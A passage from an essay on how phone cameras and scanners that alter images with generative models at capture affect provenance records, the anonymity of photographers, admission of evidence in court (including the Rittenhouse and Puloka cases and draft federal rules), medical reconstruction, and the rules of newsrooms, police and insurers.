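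The Pixel's other labels are also hard to interpret. Portraits and long exposures get the extra note "Edited with non-AI tools", even if the owner has edited nothing. So do group pictures made with Add Me, a feature that inserts the photographer from a second shot. The same note therefore covers both a blurred background and a group that never stood together, though an insurer or a relative might care about only one of these changes.

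Platforms can make this worse by shortening the record. A phone might record that a generative model redrew the roof at 60x, but a platform might reduce this to "AI info". Viewers could not then tell whether AI had redrawn the roof or generated the whole house. California's right to inspect the data will help people who want the details, but platforms could help everyone else by showing the type of change and the affected area. For iPhone photos with a reference image, they could also display the two versions side by side.

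A camera maker controls what its own record contains, so it can prevent this failure without waiting for platforms to act or cryptography to improve. Regulators can check the record by photographing a test scene and comparing what the phone added with what is disclosed in the record.

### Whether marks can identify photographers

Someone who films police violence may need the public to believe the video without the police learning who made it. A signed record helps make the video credible, but it could also reveal who filmed it, because it might contain a name, a serial number or a key that the camera also used for other photos.

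California's law separates "system provenance data", such as the type of device, from "personal provenance data", which someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. The July 2025 bill would have barred platforms from keeping personal provenance data, but the definition of that term excludes anything inside a digital signature. If a camera signed all its owner's photos with one key, a platform that preserved the signatures, as the law requires, could reveal that the photos are connected.

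Google's single-use keys and Apple's shared signature avoid this problem. Gregory also credits Apple with verifying images without collecting the photographer's location.

Anonymity makes it harder to revoke forgeries. A company must know which pictures came from a tampered phone to revoke only those pictures. Without a private list like Apple's, it would have to revoke many genuine photos as well or leave the forgeries valid.

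Goedecke, a software engineer, thinks the danger to whistleblowers is smaller than it seems. He expects that they already strip ordinary metadata, and C2PA records are just as easy to remove. He adds that attribution helps whistleblowers answer claims that their pictures are AI-generated. But removing a record that identifies a whistleblower also removes that proof, so to have both anonymity and proof, she needs a record she can safely leave attached.

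Removing the record does not guarantee anonymity either. Tiny differences between a sensor's pixels leave a faint pattern in its photos, and investigators who have the camera, or enough other pictures from it, can often match a photo to it. That risk existed before signed records, and matching the pattern takes expert work, whereas anyone can read a serial number in the metadata.

Because California will require marks by default, many people will share them without choosing to. Makers should therefore leave out any information the disclosure does not need. A record can show that a model redrew a roof at 60x zoom without including a serial number, a location or the owner's name.

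## Whether courts, clinics and insurers need stricter rules

Some people would impose stricter duties on recordings that help to decide a verdict, a diagnosis or a claim, because the people relying on them need more information. A relative who receives a long-zoom photo of a roof may only need to know that a model redrew it. A judge looking at a similar photo of a number plate also needs to know how often the model gets characters wrong, and preferably what the picture looked like before the model altered it. Others prefer one duty for all devices, mainly because a phone has no way to detect at capture what its picture will later be used to prove.

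### How a photo becomes evidence

In US federal courts, Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires anyone who offers a photo as evidence to authenticate it by producing enough evidence to support a finding that it is what they claim it is. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the photo genuine. If so, the jury decides how far to rely on it. Furman (2026) describes the authentication standard as low in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, written for the judges' committee that drafts these rules.

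Lawyers usually authenticate a photo or video in one of two ways. A witness who saw the scene can testify that the image shows it fairly and accurately. If there was no witness, as with much security footage, the lawyer can offer evidence describing the system that made the recording and showing that it produces accurate results.

The first method can easily miss an invented digit. A driver may truthfully confirm that a photo shows the right street and the right car without having been close enough to read the plate. The photo is also authentic in the legal sense, because the phone took it at that place and time, but one detail in it is unreliable. Federal courts test reliability under Rule 702, but that rule applies to expert testimony, and lawyers seldom call an expert to introduce an ordinary phone photo.

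### Zoomed video in the Rittenhouse trial

A Wisconsin court faced a related problem in November 2021 at the trial of Kyle Rittenhouse, who had shot three men, two of them fatally, during unrest in Kenosha and was later acquitted. The prosecutor wanted to enlarge a video on an iPad by pinching the screen. The defence objected that Apple's software used artificial intelligence to create an estimate of what was there. Judge Bruce Schroeder told the prosecution to show that zooming would not distort the picture, and allowed a short break to find a witness. The prosecution could not find one in time, so it played the video without zooming in. Schroeder later admitted enlarged stills as evidence after an analyst from the state crime laboratory explained how the enlarging software worked.

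The defence offered no evidence that an iPad invents content when someone zooms in on a video, and ordinary enlargement only estimates new pixels from neighbouring ones. The defence's objection would be much stronger against a phone that uses a generative model for long zoom.

### Enhanced video in *Washington v. Puloka*

In 2024 a Washington state court excluded AI-enhanced video from a murder case. Joshua Puloka faced three counts of murder, and a bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone. Puloka said he had acted in self-defence and that the video would show him trying to calm the situation, according to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*. The footage was blurred, so the defence hired a videographer, who sharpened it with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program, and processed it further in Adobe Premiere Pro.

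According to Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels*, the videographer at the hearing had no forensic training and did not know what videos the model had learned from or whether it was generative. The state's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, testified that the program had multiplied the number of pixels by about 16, added information and removed some of the original information. The prosecution's side also warned of an "illusion of clarity", while the defence called its criticisms "exaggerated and overblown", as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported.

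The court gave several reasons for excluding the enhanced version:

- Washington courts accept a new scientific method only if the relevant scientific community generally accepts it, a test known as *Frye*. The judge held that this community was forensic video analysts, not film-makers, and that the analysts had not reviewed or accepted the tool and could not reproduce its results.
- The state's version of Rule 702 requires expert evidence to be reliable and helpful, and the enhanced video was neither.
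- Any value the video had was outweighed by the risk of confusing the jury and of a long "trial within a trial" about the software.

The court's central complaint was that the video "does not show with integrity what actually happened".

The pixel count is a fairly weak argument against AI enhancement, because ordinary enlargement software can add just as many pixels. Any program that makes a picture four times as wide and four times as high produces 16 times as many pixels, so it must calculate at least 15 in every 16, or about 94 per cent. The state's expert accepted standard enlargement methods, which calculate each new pixel from its neighbours with a published formula, so another analyst can repeat the process and get the same result. But Topaz used patterns learned from other videos, and nobody in court could explain how.

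Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* notes that the unaltered video was already in evidence. The jury saw that version and convicted Puloka, who received a life sentence. The trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but Resch knew of no published US decision approving generatively enhanced video as trial evidence.

### When the camera made the change

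Both disputes were about changes made after capture. In *Puloka*, the judge could exclude the enhanced video and still leave the jury with the original. If the phone itself had altered the footage and kept no earlier version, excluding it would have left the jury with no video.

Alteration at capture also undermines one of the main arguments that Resch suggests to defence lawyers. Under the federal rules, a duplicate must accurately reproduce the original. Resch argues that a generatively enhanced video does not, so courts should treat it as a reconstruction that needs expert support. But if a phone redraws a number plate with a wrong digit before saving the photo, the redrawn version is the original, and a lawyer who asks for the original file will receive the same error.

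Courts also have a harder time finding someone to question when a phone alters an image as it records. The videographer in *Puloka* had chosen the software and could name it. A phone owner may not know that a model ran, and the people who could explain it work for the manufacturer, which is usually not a party to the case. A record of the processing, made by the phone at capture, would therefore be more useful in court than on a social media feed.

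Judges can admit a photo as evidence for one purpose and tell the jury not to use it for another. A long-zoom photo could therefore help to prove a car's colour and position but not its registration number. To set that limit well, the judge would need to know which details the AI model had generated.

### The draft federal rules

Furman's committee has drafted two rules on AI evidence. Neither was written for phone cameras, but both could apply to them.

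| Draft | What it covers | What each side must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule 707 | AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, offered without an expert | The side offering it must show that it is reliable, ordinarily through an expert, and give notice |
| Rule 901(c) | Items that generative AI may have fabricated "in whole or in part" | The challenger must first present evidence of fabrication; the other side must then show that the item is more likely than not authentic |

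Neither draft is close to taking effect. The committee published an earlier version of Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. In May 2026, it decided not to seek further comment on its revised version, and planned to consult technology experts about both rules in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October symposium that was to examine whether either rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

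One reason for the delay is that few judges have encountered the problem. Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* that the judiciary's AI survey covered nearly 1,000 judges. Furman says that only 15 respondents had dealt with deepfakes, which would be about 1.5 per cent. That is a reasonable argument for waiting on deepfakes, but poor evidence about alterations at capture, because a judge who receives a photo with one invented digit will probably never find out.

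Draft Rule 707 might cover a number plate redrawn by a phone's zoom model. If a witness looked at a grey smudge and testified that it probably read "7KBX", based on having studied thousands of other plates, a court would treat that as expert opinion. A zoom model makes much the same inference. The committee's note suggests that judges consider whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions, what records it keeps and whether others can reproduce its output. Published error rates for each zoom level would therefore help courts as well as regulators. But a manufacturer would say that its phone takes photographs and doesn't offer opinions, and the draft doesn't settle whether the rule would apply.

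Under Rule 901(c), a driver who doubts the plate in a photo must first produce evidence that generative AI fabricated part of it. A signed record that a model enlarged the picture 60 times would help, but a driver without one might have only a suspicion. The second step is also awkward because the phone did take the photo, which makes it authentic in that sense. The committee would need to specify that a genuine photo can contain a fabricated detail.

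The requirement for initial evidence protects honest people. Without it, a landlord who merely mentioned AI could force a tenant to defend every photo of a damp wall. The committee's note also points to existing limits on such tactics. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a court refused to let a defendant demonstrate how easily someone could fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a judge overturned a result after a lawyer claimed without basis that the other side's videos were "manufactured".

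For photos altered at capture, a duty to give notice seems better than a higher bar for admission, which would mainly hurt people whose only evidence is a picture from an ordinary phone. Courts could require anyone who relies on a fine detail in a phone photo to identify the phone and zoom level, and to hand over the file with its provenance record and any unaltered version. The revised Rule 707 already contains a notice requirement.

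### Scanners that fill in missing measurements

Hospitals have used learned reconstruction for several years, and generally know when a scanner is using it. An MRI scanner measures coarse and fine wave patterns, which a computer combines into an image. Each measurement takes time, so hospitals want to make fewer.

Let x be the true image, y the measurements and A the scanner's way of turning one into the other. Then

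y = Ax + noise.

If the scanner skips measurements, different images can produce the same data. The reconstruction software has to use assumptions to fill in any part of the image that the measurements don't capture. Older software uses general assumptions, such as that most of an image is smooth, while a trained network uses what it learned from complete scans of other people. The network can check its result against the measurements, but this check won't detect a false structure that lies entirely in the part they don't capture.

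In CT, the problem is usually noise, because a lower dose of X-rays is safer for the patient but makes the measurements less precise. Developers train neural networks to turn these measurements into images that look like those from a higher dose.

*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley et al., 2021) describes a competition to rebuild brain images from a quarter or an eighth of the usual measurements. Radiologists compared leading entries with the complete scans. One entry produced a blood vessel that did not exist, and another produced a bright line resembling a fluid-filled cleft. The paper presents these as examples and does not report how often such errors occur in hospitals.

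In *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases* (2022), Jensen and colleagues tested how well radiologists could find real abnormalities. They scanned 51 people at a standard dose and at a dose about 65 per cent lower, using a network to reconstruct the low-dose images. The network improved image quality, and radiologists could still detect growths larger than half a centimetre, but they were worse at identifying what the growths were, and less confident. The lower dose may explain part of this loss, so the study does not isolate the network's effect. But it shows that a better-looking scan can be less useful for diagnosis, much as a sharper phone photo can be less accurate.

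Regulators deal with this risk before a scanner is used on patients. In the United States, makers of reconstruction software commonly have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is as safe and effective as a comparable device already on sale. They must also give professional users information about hazards and precautions. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommended stating in the instructions that a device uses AI and describing its performance and known limitations. EU law requires instructions for medical devices to cover performance and remaining risks. These disclosures go to the hospital, and patients don't normally see them.

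The European Commission exempts "medical image technical processing or reconstruction within medical devices" from the AI Act's marking duty. Its examples are annotations, boxes, contours, circles and heatmaps added to or laid over an image. The word "reconstruction" naturally covers a network that fills in missing measurements, but none of the examples resembles one.

The exemption is probably sound for images that stay within a hospital. If a scanner used the same network for every patient, a radiologist would learn nothing new from a mark on each image. Testing and instructions are more useful because they can show where the network fails. Professional training alone is a weaker safeguard. The radiologists in the MRI competition had complete scans for comparison, but a radiologist with only the reconstructed image might see no reason to doubt a plausible blood vessel.

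These safeguards are missing when a patient photographs a mole and sends the picture to a dermatologist. The doctor is trained, but nobody has approved the phone's camera for diagnosis, and software that smooths skin could blur the irregular edge the doctor is looking for. Clinics that invite such photos should tell patients which camera modes to avoid, or provide an app that requests less processed images from the phone.

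### Newsrooms, police and insurers

News agencies have long had stricter rules than the public, but their older rules relied on the camera to record accurately. In 2015 Reuters told freelance photographers to send only pictures that the camera had saved as JPEGs, not ones processed from raw files. The agency wanted speed and fewer opportunities for manipulation. That rule works badly with a phone that adds detail to its JPEGs, because the raw file may be closer to what the sensor recorded.

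The Associated Press's 2023 rule does not allow generative AI to add or remove any element of a photo, video or sound recording. Read literally, this covers changes made at capture, but photographers can follow it only if they know what their phones do. World Press Photo, which runs a major photojournalism competition, more specifically bans AI enlargement tools that introduce new information. A news agency could apply the same principle to cameras by listing the zoom levels and modes its photographers may use. It would still need to check pictures from bystanders, since it did not choose their phones.

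Police rules tend to protect a recording once it exists. California's guidance on body cameras, in section 832.18 of its Penal Code, recommends that agencies adopt measures against tampering, deletion and unauthorised copying. These measures would preserve a face the camera had generated just as they would a real one. According to Resch, the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, whose members include police agencies, has warned that machine learning makes it hard to identify and repeat the steps applied to an image. When buying cameras, a police force could require the supplier to disable generative alteration or save the video from before that step.

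European police may not have to mark recordings altered by generative AI, because the AI Act exempts systems that the law authorises for investigating crime. But the European Commission says this exemption does not affect rules on the disclosure and admissibility of evidence. So a defendant could still have a right to learn about an alteration that the police did not have to mark.

The law can set strict rules for a device with a clear purpose, such as a speed camera. Under section 20 of Britain's Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988, a court can accept a speed camera's record only if the government has approved that type of device and the police met the conditions of approval. A similar requirement would be reasonable for a camera that automatically reads number plates and issues fines, though it would be absurd to apply it to every phone.

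Published insurance rules about AI inside cameras are hard to find. Some insurers ask customers to photograph damage through apps, such as those from Truepic, that verify when and where the picture was taken. This helps against fraud, but the app may still receive an image that the phone has altered. On phones that allow it, the app could request raw sensor data. Insurers could more simply ask customers to stand close to the damage and avoid digital zoom, which costs nothing and removes much of the need for generated detail. An insurer that gives no such instruction should not reject an honest claim because the customer's phone redrew part of the image.

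### Whether the phone needs to know

The objection that a phone cannot predict how people will use its pictures is correct for most photos. A holiday snapshot may become evidence if someone later notices a stolen car in the background, but a rule that applied only to photos taken as evidence would not have protected it.

But the objection applies to fewer devices than it seems. The makers of dashcams, body cameras and medical scanners know what their products are for, and the developers of an insurer's app know why it opens the camera. They can reasonably be held to stricter duties from the start, such as publishing error rates and turning generative alteration off by default.

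For ordinary phones, the law can place the stricter duty on the person who later uses the picture for a serious purpose. A lawyer, editor or insurer knows what is at stake and can ask for the file, check how the phone made it and look for other evidence. But they can check only what the phone kept, so this approach also requires a modest duty for every phone to record, at capture, that a generative model ran and, where practical, to keep a way to recover the earlier picture.

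The burden of that common duty looks acceptable. Masud and colleagues' method adds about 180 KB to each photo. If one photo in a thousand later mattered in a dispute, phones would store about 180 MB of recovery data for each photo that needed it, which is less than many people keep in forgotten videos. The recovered picture is an estimate, so a court would still prefer a signed copy of the original where one exists. The owner should be able to remove the data before sharing a family photo.

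The common duty also keeps a graded system from favouring people with expensive equipment. A company can buy approved cameras and hire an expert, while a tenant usually has only a phone and whatever it saved by default.
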